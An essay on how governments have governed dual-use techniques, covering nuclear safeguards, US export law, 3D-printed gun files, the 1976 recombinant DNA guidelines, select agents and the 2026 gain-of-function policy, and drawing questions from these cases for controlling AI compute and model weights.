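# Governing a widely known technique: recombinant DNA, cryptography, DNA synthesis and the control points left for AI

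## Techniques, artifacts and how control of an artifact works

Technology governance consists of the laws, treaties, funding conditions and professional norms that governments and other institutions use to try to keep a technology's benefits and limit its harms. Much of it concerns dual-use technologies, which serve both peaceful and harmful purposes. Since the Second World War, governments have made such rules for nuclear energy, cryptography and genetic engineering, and they are now making them for artificial intelligence (AI). The rules differ greatly between technologies, largely because some apply to a thing and others to a method.

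An artifact is an object that someone can count, locate and withhold, such as a canister of enriched uranium, a centrifuge or a computer chip. A technique is a method that people can write down, learn and repeat, such as splicing a gene into a bacterium or training a neural network (the kind of program behind modern AI, which learns from examples). A state that sells a canister no longer has it, and an inspector can count the ones that remain. But when a chemist teaches a student a method, both of them know it, and nobody can take that knowledge back.

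Most technologies combine technique and artifact. Enriching uranium takes a method, much of which is public, as well as uranium, precision rotors and a building full of machines. Gene splicing takes enzymes and living cells. Encryption, the scrambling of messages so that only the holder of a key can read them, is close to pure technique, since a competent programmer can produce it with a textbook and an ordinary computer. AI combines both. Anyone can read how to train a model, but training a leading one takes large numbers of specialised chips and produces a file of learned numbers, the model weights, which the developer can guard or give away. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, accordingly treats each technology as a group of devices, systems and technical knowledge. Nuclear weapons have depended for eighty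 years on a chokepoint, meaning a scarce input or service that users need and few suppliers provide. A regulator of any known technique has to find out whether it still depends on one.

### Nuclear safeguards

Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957. Under the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and to let the agency check that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The checks go by the name of safeguards, and the routine is close to a bank audit. The state declares its material and the places that hold it. Plant operators measure what comes in and what goes out. Inspectors weigh and sample items to test the operators' figures, then put seals on containers and leave cameras running, so that anyone who opens a container between visits leaves a trace. For each plant they also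 draw up a balance:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

The result is almost never exactly zero, because measurements contain errors and material sticks to pipes and filters. So the agency needs a figure for how much missing material would matter.

That figure is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which the agency cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kg for plutonium. For uranium, it is 25 kg of uranium-235 if the material is highly enriched (at least 20 percent uranium-235) and 75 kg if it is below that level and so needs more enrichment before it can be used in a bomb. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns against reading these numbers as the minimum for a weapon. They allow for losses in conversion and manufacture, and the US Department of Energy, which makes different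 assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kg for plutonium.

Budgets help keep the threshold at 8 kg, even though physics supplies the unit. Inspectors aim to visit often enough that nobody could divert a significant quantity between visits, so cutting the threshold to 4 kg would require about twice as many inspections, and the agency is chronically short of money. Moore says the issue is politically charged among member states, and accepts that the system arguably has a "hole" if a state can build a weapon from less than the official amount.

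The method works even less well at large plants. A plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent has an uncertainty of 80 kg in its annual balance, which is ten significant quantities. One remedy is near-real-time accountancy, which the U.S. Code's *§ 6324. Definitions* defines as continuous verification through frequent physical inventories and instruments inside the process.

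These controls do not restrict knowledge of bomb physics, though the United States at first tried to control information as well. Its Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a single commission ownership of fissionable material and the related technical information, and President Truman spoke of Americans as "trustees of this new force". The Soviet Union tested a bomb three years later, after its spies had penetrated the wartime Manhattan Project. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) recounts that this security failure leads the philosopher Toby Ord to doubt that even that level of security could keep an AI project's key ideas from rivals for long. Vermeer draws the general lesson that a leaked secret cannot be made secret again and a determined research programme can reach the same result without theft. Efforts against proliferation therefore settled on physical things that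 outsiders can monitor: fissile material, weapons tests and delivery systems. A physics graduate may understand how an implosion bomb works, but making the plutonium for one requires a reactor and a reprocessing plant.

Nuclear weapons have spread less than people feared. President Kennedy thought that 15, 20 or 25 nations might have the bomb by the 1970s. By Vermeer's count, dozens of nations could have built or acquired nuclear weapons, but only ten have, including South Africa, which dismantled its arsenal. Inspections don't fully explain this, because control of an artifact also needs the consent of enough of those who hold it. Hatz reports the view of Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues that the 1968 treaty became possible only once the two superpowers were each vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop further spread. An earlier American proposal, the Baruch Plan, would have put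 all dangerous nuclear activity under an international body. In their account, it failed because the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to lock in US dominance.

Most of the failures have come from outside the declared material. Iraq, a party to the treaty, ran a secret enrichment programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites, and the outside world learned its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea joined the treaty, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. Coverage is also uneven. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency checks only specified items in India, Israel and Pakistan, and that in the five nuclear-weapon states that belong to the treaty it checks selected facilities that those states have offered. Vermeer thinks that Atoms for Peace, the 1950s US programme that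 spread civilian nuclear technology, probably accelerated proliferation, although it also produced much of the later control system.

A seal lets an inspector see that someone has cut it, though it can't stop anyone with bolt cutters. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, calls this standard tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof and recommends it for any future monitoring of AI chips. The standard is enough where other states have time to react after tampering is detected and before a bomb is built.

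### Know-how and the law of exports

Published physics also leaves out much of what a weapon-maker, or any experimenter, has to know. Tacit knowledge, an idea from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, is skill that people have but cannot fully write down, such as recognizing a sound weld or knowing which step of a procedure fails when rushed. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to copy a new type of gas laser. He found none that had succeeded using published papers alone. The laboratories that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser.

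The need for skill gives regulators some help, since a published technique can still spread slowly. But the help is temporary, because people take their skill with them when they move, and engineers keep building it into kits, machines and software so that later users don't need it.

The US government has tried hardest to regulate know-how, along with goods, through export law. An export control requires a government licence before goods, software or technical information go to a foreign country or person. The peacetime system dates from the Export Control Act of 1949, which gave the Commerce Department authority over both critical commodities and technical knowledge, according to a review in Phenomenal World of Mario Daniels and John Krige's history *Knowledge Regulation and National Security in Postwar America* (2022). From the start, the United States needed the cooperation of West European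 countries, which traded more with the Soviet bloc than it did and could have kept supplying Moscow during an embargo. In 1976 a panel under Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments, urged the Defense Department to tighten control over transfers of technology. The panel played down the danger of reverse engineering because, in its view, a rival learns less from taking a finished product apart than from being shown how to make it.

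The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now controls dual-use items under the Export Administration Regulations, while the State Department runs a separate list for arms. Three BIS concepts often come up in arguments about AI.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export as any shipment or transmission out of the United States, in any manner, including by email.

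A deemed export occurs when someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code, the human-readable form of a program, to a foreign person there. The law treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, even though nothing crosses a border. The definition excludes object code, the form that a machine runs. The justification, according to the University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports*, is that laboratory work is "an effective way to access sensitive technical information", meaning tacit knowledge. Permanent residents and people with protected status, such as refugees, are exempt. *Deemed Export*, the staff guidance at SLAC, a US national laboratory in California, counts hands-on training and even the sight of revealing equipment as possible releases. An older version of the rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations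 (2014), also listed the use abroad of personal knowledge or technical experience acquired in the United States, which seems very hard for officials to check.

The published-information exclusion, by contrast, removes unclassified technology and software from the regulations once they are available to the public without restrictions on further dissemination. *§ 734.7 Published*, in the eCFR, the online edition of federal rules, lists the usual routes: subscriptions, libraries, open conferences and public websites. It also covers a manuscript sent to a journal in the hope of publication. A neighbouring provision, the Code of Federal Regulations' *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (2024), exempts research results that their authors intend to publish. The reasoning is practical as well as constitutional, because a licence requirement on something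 that any foreign reader can download protects very little. As a result, the holder of a piece of technology can in most cases end the government's control over it by publishing it.

Two exceptions remain. One covers certain encryption software and is left over from a long dispute between the government and cryptographers. The other covers files for printing guns.

### A published design for a controlled thing

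American gun law works largely by controlling an artifact, the gun itself. Licensed manufacturers mark each frame or receiver with a serial number, dealers keep records of sales, and police can use those records to trace a weapon. In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group that publishes gun designs, produced the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol that anyone with a 3D printer could make from computer files. Popular Science's *3D-Printed Gun Files Aren't Free Speech, Court Rules* called it "not, by any metric, a good gun." But it has no serial number, and whoever prints one never deals with the licensed manufacturer where the record-keeping begins.

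The State Department first treated the files for printing guns as an arms export, and the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, left the restriction in place. In April 2018 government lawyers were still arguing that printed weapons posed a unique threat to world peace and national security. Later that month they settled and agreed to let the files go online, according to the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Litigation Highlight State of Washington v. United States Department of State* (2019). Eight states and the District of Columbia sued, and the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington invalidated the permission in *State of Washington v. United States Department of State* (2019). In 2020 the executive branch moved many firearms, with their files, from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's, but a second court order held back the print files until May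 2021, when a Ninth Circuit decision lifting the order took effect.

A BIS notice in the Federal Register, *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2021), explains the current rule. Anyone who wants to post a file online needs a licence first if software can turn that file, with little or no extra work, into machine instructions for a complete gun, a frame or a receiver. A written account of how the pistol works needs no licence. The requirement begins at the point where the recipient no longer needs any skill, which seems right, since a print-ready file replaces the tacit knowledge the recipient would otherwise need. Eight years of argument had settled which department issues the licence, but no one could recall the copies that visitors had downloaded in the meantime.

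New Jersey tried to stop distribution of the files within the state. After its attorney general threatened legal action in July 2018, Defense Distributed took the files off its website and began mailing them to customers on USB drives. That November the legislature made it a crime to give an unlicensed person in New Jersey digital instructions that may be used to program a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part. The group put its files back online in 2020, with screening that blocks people outside the United States and New Jersey residents who lack a federal firearms licence. The law therefore changed what an identifiable publisher was willing to do, but it is harder to enforce against people who already hold copies.

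In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), the Third Circuit rejected Defense Distributed's argument that all computer code is speech. The court accepted that the First Amendment can cover code, but excluded purely functional code that has no expressive purpose or use. To decide whether code is covered, judges must consider its technical nature, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for and what, if anything, it communicates. The court borrowed a scholar's example that robbing a bank may be the best way to teach bank robbery, but nobody has a constitutional right to do it. The court did not decide whether the gun files at issue are speech, because the complaint did not explain what the files were or how they worked, and the plaintiffs had turned down a chance to amend it.

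Defense Distributed (2026) has petitioned the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more". New Jersey filed its opposition on November 25, 2026, and a week later the docket in *Defense Distributed v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) still listed no decision on whether to hear the case. The answer to the First Amendment question will matter for other files that do something when a machine runs them, including model weights.

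Officials have meanwhile gone back to targeting physical goods. In July 2026 New Jersey sued a Pennsylvania man whom it describes as one of the largest suppliers of products for making untraceable guns (Law360, *New Jersey AG Targets Pa. Ghost Gun Kit Seller*). In October, San Diego County sued Polymaker, which makes the plastic filament used in 3D printers, over its marketing ties to printed firearms (Edwards 2026, *San Diego County Sues Filament Maker Over Its 2A Ties*, written for a gun-rights outlet). Kits of gun parts are a reasonable target, but filament is a poor chokepoint because many firms produce it and nearly all of it goes into harmless objects.

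### The RAND comparison

Guns and plutonium are two points on a wide range. Vermeer compares four technologies that people often propose as models for AI governance and summarizes their characteristics as follows.

| Technology | Poses safety or security risks | Dual use | Hard for newcomers to develop | Has physical assets that a government can control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
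| Internet | No | Yes | Less and less | Yes |
| Encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The last column matters most to the argument. Encryption is the only one of the four technologies without physical assets that a government can control. Vermeer presents its history as a cautionary tale in which determined users obtained strong encryption despite export limits, which cost American firms sales and left weak ciphers in products for years. Genetic engineering had low barriers too, but researchers shared a view of the risk, and they worked in laboratories with cell cultures that rules could cover. The internet is marked "yes" because it runs on hardware, which governments have used to exert control when they wanted to.

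Vermeer considers three scenarios for AI. If dangerous AI requires great resources and depends on hardware that outsiders can monitor, parts of the nuclear model may fit, though they would no longer fit if people could one day easily build dangerous models on general-purpose hardware. If AI poses little risk, the internet's light, privately led governance will be enough. If AI is both dangerous and easy to build, Vermeer leans towards the norms and professional consensus of genetic engineering, and advises caution about any mechanism that depends mainly on stopping the distribution of software or model weights.

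The table's "no" for genetic engineering under dual use is debatable. It describes 1975, when biologists met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety rules, and it holds only because Vermeer sets aside synthetic biology and biological weapons. Few people would answer "no" for the DNA technology of 2026. The yes-or-no format also hides differences of degree. Uranium and internet cables both count as controllable physical assets, yet a state can run a secret network far more easily than a secret enrichment plant. Finally, Vermeer chose the four cases because influential people were already citing them. That makes sense for testing popular comparisons, but it is a weak basis for a general law.

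Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain and collected the standard objections to the comparison. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the whole economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, private companies lead its development, experts disagree about its risks, and it changes quickly and unpredictably. Hatz accepts these differences but defends the comparison because much of its value does not depend on the two cases being alike. The comparison supplies concepts for thinking about rivalry between states and makes it possible to discuss ambitious proposals. It can also usefully show that a policy that worked for plutonium would fail for software.

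That defence is a persuasive reason to draw questions from the old cases, but not to copy their institutions. Export controls in particular tend to be copied out of habit. In *Export Control as National Security Policy*, a 2023 exchange in Issues in Science and Technology, a Harvard researcher complained that officials rarely discuss when such controls are the wrong tool, and noted that countries need at least two years to harmonise a new one. A Yale researcher in the same exchange objected that export controls restrict users when they should restrict harmful use.

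### Five questions for any control

Ansari gives three reasons why policymakers like to regulate compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models: outsiders can detect it, suppliers can withhold it, and anyone can measure it in arithmetic operations. Plutonium shares these properties, but gun files and encryption software mostly lack them. The histories of those two cases show that it also matters whether substitutes are available elsewhere and how much a control burdens people who mean no harm. This gives five questions to ask about any proposed control.

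1. What scarce input does the technique still need? A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, however much physics its builder knows. A printed pistol needs a printer and some plastic.

2. How few hold that input? Rules are cheap to apply when a handful of states or companies supply everyone, and those suppliers also have to agree. The early embargo on the Soviet bloc depended on Western Europe for that reason.

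3. Can anyone see its use? Inspectors can weigh uranium and check a seal. Copying a file leaves nothing for them to find, unless the copy passes through a service that keeps records.

4. Does a substitute exist outside the rule's reach? It may be a foreign supplier, a different method, or an old copy on someone's hard drive. Time matters here as well, because a substitute that takes ten years to develop leaves a useful control in place for ten years.

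5. What does the rule cost legitimate users? Safeguards leave civilian nuclear power running under inspection. Limits on encryption weakened the security of ordinary people's communications, and the user whom the government most wanted to stop could get the strong version anyway.

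## Recombinant DNA: rules attached to funding and laboratories

Gene splicing joins DNA from different organisms to make recombinant DNA. Researchers in California worked out the method in the early 1970s, using enzymes that cut DNA at particular short sequences and leave ends that stick to each other. A biologist can cut a gene out of the DNA of a frog or a virus, join it into a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy) and put the plasmid into a bacterium. The bacterium copies the foreign gene each time it divides, and may also make the protein that the gene encodes. The method made it possible to study single genes and to manufacture proteins such as insulin. Anyone with a microbiology laboratory, the enzymes and the published papers could use the method.

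The fears began because nearly everyone used the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, some strains of which live in the human gut. In June 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor in New York that she planned to put genes from SV40, a virus that causes cancer in hamster cells, into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, contacted Berg and insisted that the experiment stop. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, recounts that Mertz dropped the project, while Berg at first saw no real danger in it. According to Pollack and Cobb (2022), in *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?*, Pollack and a colleague then drafted a warning to the journals *Science* and *Nature* but never sent it.

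Pollack had reason to worry about the researchers as well as the virus. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains that many of those taking up the method were biochemists, who tended to regard viruses as chemical reagents and had not learned the precautions that microbiologists routinely take.

### The moratorium and Asilomar

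By the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer in San Francisco had put a plasmid carrying antibiotic-resistance genes into *E. coli*, where it worked. Other laboratories wrote to ask for plasmids, and some wanted to do the tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up, according to Time's *Doomsday*. Cohen's plasmid was briefly a chokepoint, and he asked recipients to promise not to use it for the most worrying experiments. This control could not last, because a laboratory with one plasmid can grow as many copies as it likes.

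In July 1974 a committee led by Berg published an open letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974). The committee asked scientists to defer only two types of experiment, though people often remember the letter as a moratorium on all recombinant DNA research. The first type would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and the second would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The committee also asked researchers to think carefully before splicing ordinary animal DNA into bacteria, and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of biomedical research, to write guidelines. It admitted that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen.

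The signatories included Cohen and Boyer, who had as much to lose from a delay as anyone. The National Library of Medicine calls the pause the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and reports that everyone observed it. The pause was short and covered only two kinds of experiment, which made it much easier to observe than an open-ended ban on a field would be.

The pause also could not settle the safety question that prompted it, because biologists could hardly measure the hazards without doing some of the experiments. *Trust in Science* quotes Philippe Kourilsky, who took part in the later talks, asking how anyone could find out the truth without "taking a minimum of risk". The answer was containment, which meant doing the experiments in rooms and organisms from which little could escape.

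About 150 scientists from several countries met for four days in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California, with a few lawyers and 16 journalists also attending. Most of the scientists agreed that the research should resume under strict rules. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, they adopted the principles that containment should be an essential part of an experiment's design and that the strength of the containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible.

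### How the 1976 Guidelines worked

NIH issued its Guidelines in July 1976. They sorted experiments by the source of the DNA and the organism that would carry it, and gave each type a P level of containment for the laboratory and an EK level for the bacterium. EK refers to *E. coli* K-12, the standard laboratory strain.

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard microbiological practice |
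| P2 | A few extra precautions, such as not creating aerosols |
| P3 | Negative air pressure, so that air flows into the laboratory and not out |
| P4 | Airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving, as for the most dangerous known pathogens |
| EK1 | Ordinary K-12, which is unlikely to colonise the human bowel |
| EK2 | A weakened K-12, of which about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory |
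| EK3 | An EK2 strain that has also passed feeding tests in animals |

A laboratory could trade physical containment (P1 to P4) against biological containment (EK1 to EK3). In a "shotgun" experiment, the biologist cuts up all of an organism's DNA and clones the pieces without knowing what each contains. Doing this with DNA from monkeys or people required either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3, while P1 with EK1 was enough for DNA from harmless bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli*. The rules were stricter for donors more closely related to humans because their DNA was thought more likely to contain viruses or genes that could affect people.

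The EK levels were a clever part of the scheme because a spilled culture would probably die by itself, so safety did not depend entirely on researchers being careful. Roy Curtiss at the University of Alabama spent more than a year building the first EK2 strain, which needed nutrients that hardly exist outside a laboratory and died in the presence of bile. NIH then certified particular combinations of strain and plasmid, and researchers had to use those.

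The Guidelines also prohibited six kinds of work outright:

- cloning DNA from the more dangerous pathogens and some cancer viruses
- cloning genes for potent toxins such as botulinum
- making plant pathogens more virulent or widening their host range
- giving microbes drug resistance that they do not acquire naturally, where this could undermine treatment
- releasing any recombinant organism into the environment
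- growing more than 10 litres of a recombinant organism known to make a harmful product

NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee interpreted the rules and could recommend exceptions and amendments. Each institution had to set up its own committee, now called an institutional biosafety committee, to review experiments and check the laboratories. After 1978 these committees had to include people from outside the institution. NIH could enforce the rules by withdrawing funding, and it paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects. A university that broke the rules risked losing NIH money for far more than one experiment.

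The rules applied to the laboratories where people used recombinant DNA and to the grants that funded those laboratories. They did not restrict what scientists could publish or teach, and the technique stayed public.

### Cambridge and the companies

A series of bills to regulate recombinant DNA research failed in Congress in 1977 and 1978, but Cambridge, Massachusetts, did pass a law regulating it. The National Library of Medicine is therefore wrong to say that none of the federal, state and local proposals became law.

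In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, a frequent opponent of the university, held public hearings at which eminent biologists contradicted one another, and the city council halted P3 and P4 research for several months. It then appointed a review board of residents, including a nurse, an engineer and a heating-oil dealer, none of whom worked on recombinant DNA. The board questioned scientists from both sides and in January 1977 unanimously recommended that the research go ahead with some additional safeguards. The following month the council made the NIH Guidelines binding in the city, set up a municipal biohazards committee and banned P4 work. A few other towns and two states, Maryland and New York, also passed laws on recombinant DNA research.

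This was the first time that people outside science had decided the terms, and they settled on roughly the same ones as the scientists had. The ordinance also covered laboratories that took no NIH money, which the Guidelines could not. Cambridge extended it to commercial work in 1981, and biotechnology companies still came. Clear rules may have helped a little by settling the argument in advance, but having Harvard and MIT nearby surely mattered more.

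Elsewhere, companies could legally ignore the Guidelines. Most said they followed them, and in 1980 NIH set up a procedure for firms to submit their plans voluntarily. Companies had reasons to comply. A firm that had an accident after ignoring the national standard would have looked very bad in court, and many company scientists came from universities that worked under the rules.

Commercial pressure tested the rules inside universities too. Stanford filed for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, a few months after the call for a moratorium, and Boyer helped found Genentech in 1976. Stanford argued that a patent would help it control the technology safely. In the race to clone insulin, Yi finds little evidence that anyone effectively regulated the technology's use. In early 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene with a plasmid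 that NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved plasmid, but the breach became public and led to questions in the Senate. A Harvard team trying to clone the human gene needed P4 containment, so it took its experiment to a laboratory at Porton Down, a military research site in England. Genentech's partners avoided much of this difficulty by building the gene chemically, because synthetic DNA faced looser rules than DNA copied from human tissue.

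The San Francisco breach was minor, and nobody has suggested that it endangered anyone. But it happened at a leading university that depended on NIH money, in a field that was supposedly regulating itself well, and it came to light some time later, so it is hard to be confident that the reported violations were the only ones.

### Why the rules loosened

The Guidelines allowed for amendment, and NIH soon amended them. In December 1978 it exempted some experiments and lowered the containment required for many others. It made further revisions in 1980 and the years after, until most work with *E. coli* K-12 needed little more than good laboratory practice. In 1981 David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, and another biologist proposed making the Guidelines voluntary. The advisory committee kept them compulsory but weakened them further.

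Several kinds of evidence supported this. Volunteers who swallowed K-12 soon stopped excreting it, which suggested that the strain could not establish itself in the gut. At a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, infectious disease specialists concluded that adding a few foreign genes would not turn K-12 into an epidemic pathogen, because a bacterium needs many traits working together to spread and cause illness. That year, molecular biologists discovered that animal genes are usually interrupted by stretches of DNA that cells edit out before making a protein. Bacteria cannot do this editing, so most animal genes taken straight from a chromosome would not work in them.

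Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin at NIH ran the most direct test. They spliced DNA from polyoma, a virus that infects mice and can give them tumours, into K-12 bacteria, then fed the bacteria to mice or injected them. Tiny amounts of polyoma virus can infect mice, but the live bacteria infected none. Critics objected that some preparations carrying two joined copies of the viral DNA did infect mice when injected, and that one virus in one strain could not represent every possible combination. Both objections were fair, though even those preparations were far less infectious than the natural virus. The Guidelines had delayed the test by requiring a P4 laboratory, and its results then did more than any other experiment to get the Guidelines relaxed.

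By then biologists had also cloned genes in hundreds of laboratories with no known illness from a recombinant organism. This was limited evidence of safety, because few laboratories were looking for subtle effects and containment was in force for part of the time. Together with the other findings, however, it made the original fears look much less plausible.

### How much the success proves

Asilomar's reputation as a model for governing new technology is partly deserved. Scientists warned of the risks before any accident, accepted limits on their own work, and then removed those limits when the evidence changed. Regulators seldom remove limits for that reason. Berg later suggested that this early caution contributed much to the field's success by reassuring the public.

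But the feared hazards did not appear when the rules were relaxed, so they were probably small all along, and nobody can credit the Guidelines with preventing them. The episode does show that a funder can get most researchers to follow burdensome precautions against an uncertain risk. The funder had unusual advantages. One agency paid for most of the work, and the researchers were few, knew each other and wanted to publish, so colleagues would read how they had done their experiments. The burden was also temporary. If the polyoma mice had fallen ill, the same scientists would have faced years of strict containment while foreign and commercial competitors continued their work, and it is impossible to know how well the consensus would have held.

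The organisers had also kept the agenda narrow. Yi notes the common criticism that the meeting treated risk as a technical matter for experts and left out ethical and social questions, as well as most of the people the technology might affect. Biological weapons were also off the agenda. One of the conference's working groups warned that military use might be the greatest danger, but the rules that came out of Asilomar concerned accidents. A P3 laboratory can't contain microbes if the people working inside choose to release them.

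Soviet scientists attended Asilomar. Their government had signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, but at about the time of the conference it was building a secret biological weapons programme under the cover of a civilian organisation, Biopreparat. The programme grew to employ tens of thousands of people, some of whom used genetic engineering to make plague and other bacteria resistant to antibiotics. This work was close to the first type of experiment that Berg's committee had asked the world to defer. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Neither the norm nor the funding sanction had restrained it, and the treaty did little more, because it had no inspections and a fermenter for weapons looks very like one for vaccines.

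CRISPR, a gene-editing method that became widely available after 2012, is cheaper and more precise than earlier ones. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared it irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the safety questions were resolved and society broadly agreed. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese investigators concluded that he had raised the money himself and used forged ethics papers, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison. Several scientists abroad had known of his plans, and some had told him to stop, but none had warned the public.

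The norm had some effect. Condemnation was nearly universal, and few scientists have openly tried to follow him. But the threat of punishment could not stop a determined person who had his own funds and needed only skills and equipment found in many fertility clinics.

### Listed pathogens

The United States has a second system for dangerous organisms that works much more like nuclear safeguards. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a microbiologist with ties to white supremacists, ordered plague bacteria by mail from a commercial collection. Prosecutors had to charge him with fraud because possessing plague was legal. Congress regulated transfers of such organisms in 1996, and after the anthrax letters of 2001 it also regulated possession.

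The resulting select-agent rules cover several dozen pathogens and toxins, including anthrax, plague and Ebola. Anyone who wants to hold one must register with the federal government, whoever pays for the research. The FBI screens the people who will have access. Laboratories must keep inventories, accept inspections and report any theft, loss or release. Violations can be crimes. The rules also cover genetic material that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus, so a laboratory cannot avoid them by keeping the virus only as DNA.

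This is artifact control, and it addresses the weakness of the NIH Guidelines by binding people who don't want a grant. But pathogens are hard to control this way. An inspector can weigh plutonium and calculate how much is missing, but someone who takes a trace of a bacterial culture leaves the vial looking full and can grow more at home. Anthrax also occurs in soil, and a laboratory can now build some viruses from purchased DNA, which is why controls on DNA suppliers have become a separate subject. Vetting also has limits. The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters came from a scientist at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory.

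A list also names only known organisms, so it may not cover an experiment that turns an unlisted virus into a dangerous one until someone updates the list.

### The rules in 2026

That drawback is central to the long dispute over gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a pathogen in ways that may make it more transmissible or harmful, often to learn what might arise in nature. The dispute began in earnest in 2011, when two laboratories made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. The government paused funding for some of this work in 2014, lifted the pause in 2017 and issued a broader policy in 2024. Wolinetz (2024) summarised the rules for a Senate committee and observed that policy seldom moves as quickly as science. In May 2025 President Trump ordered an end to federal funding of "dangerous" gain-of-function research.

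NIH first tried to apply that order in July 2025, when it suspended funding for 40 experiments. Reason (2025) reported that even critics of gain-of-function research objected, because the suspended experiments included work on bacteria and fungi that posed minimal risk to the public.

The full policy, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came a year later and is dated July 20. It replaces the 2024 policy and relies on a judgement of risk rather than lists of agents. Research is dangerous gain-of-function if it could cause "significant negative societal consequences" and if it seeks, achieves or carries a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible, helping it to evade vaccines or drugs, changing which hosts it infects, or reviving an extinct one. Federal agencies may not fund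 such research. They may fund work that only might lead to it, but a new independent body must review the work first, and the researchers must change the experiment so that it stays out of the prohibited category.

Applying the definition takes judgement, so the result depends on who applies it. The lead researcher first decides whether a project meets the definition and attests to the answer in writing, but a researcher who wants a grant has a reason to answer no. To offset this incentive, the policy requires each institution to have a review group of at least five experts and allows the national body to audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. A researcher whose project unexpectedly meets the definition must stop and report it within 24 hours. Violators can lose their funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years, and a false certification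 can expose an institution to a fraud claim by the government.

NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) presents the policy as the first explicit prohibition on such research. Scientists were divided. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology objected that the broad categories would hamper the response to future outbreaks. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, thought agencies could apply the text in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Lipsitch's worry seems the more telling, because he supports the aim and because the suspensions of 2025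 had already shown how an agency can misjudge which experiments are dangerous. In late November NIH was still holding back the projects it had flagged, pending its own instructions, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*.

Purely computational work, including software that designs new biological agents, is exempt from the ban unless it involves listed foreign countries, institutions or people. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make the designed organism. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* notes that an interagency group will instead monitor how AI and biology develop together. The 1976 rules drew a similar boundary, covering laboratory work but not knowledge. This boundary is easier to enforce than a ban on ideas, but someone has to notice when a design becomes an experiment.

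The 1976 Guidelines are still in force, though much amended. NIH (2024), for example, added containment requirements for gene-drive organisms, which pass a chosen gene to nearly all their offspring and could spread it through a wild population. Since June 2025 NIH has expected institutions to publish their biosafety committees' minutes. But NIH now plans to replace the whole document. Its *Request for Comment* (2026), issued in August, contains a draft policy that would cover known or potential risks to human health from disease-causing microbes, genetically modified cells and organisms other than plants, and toxins.

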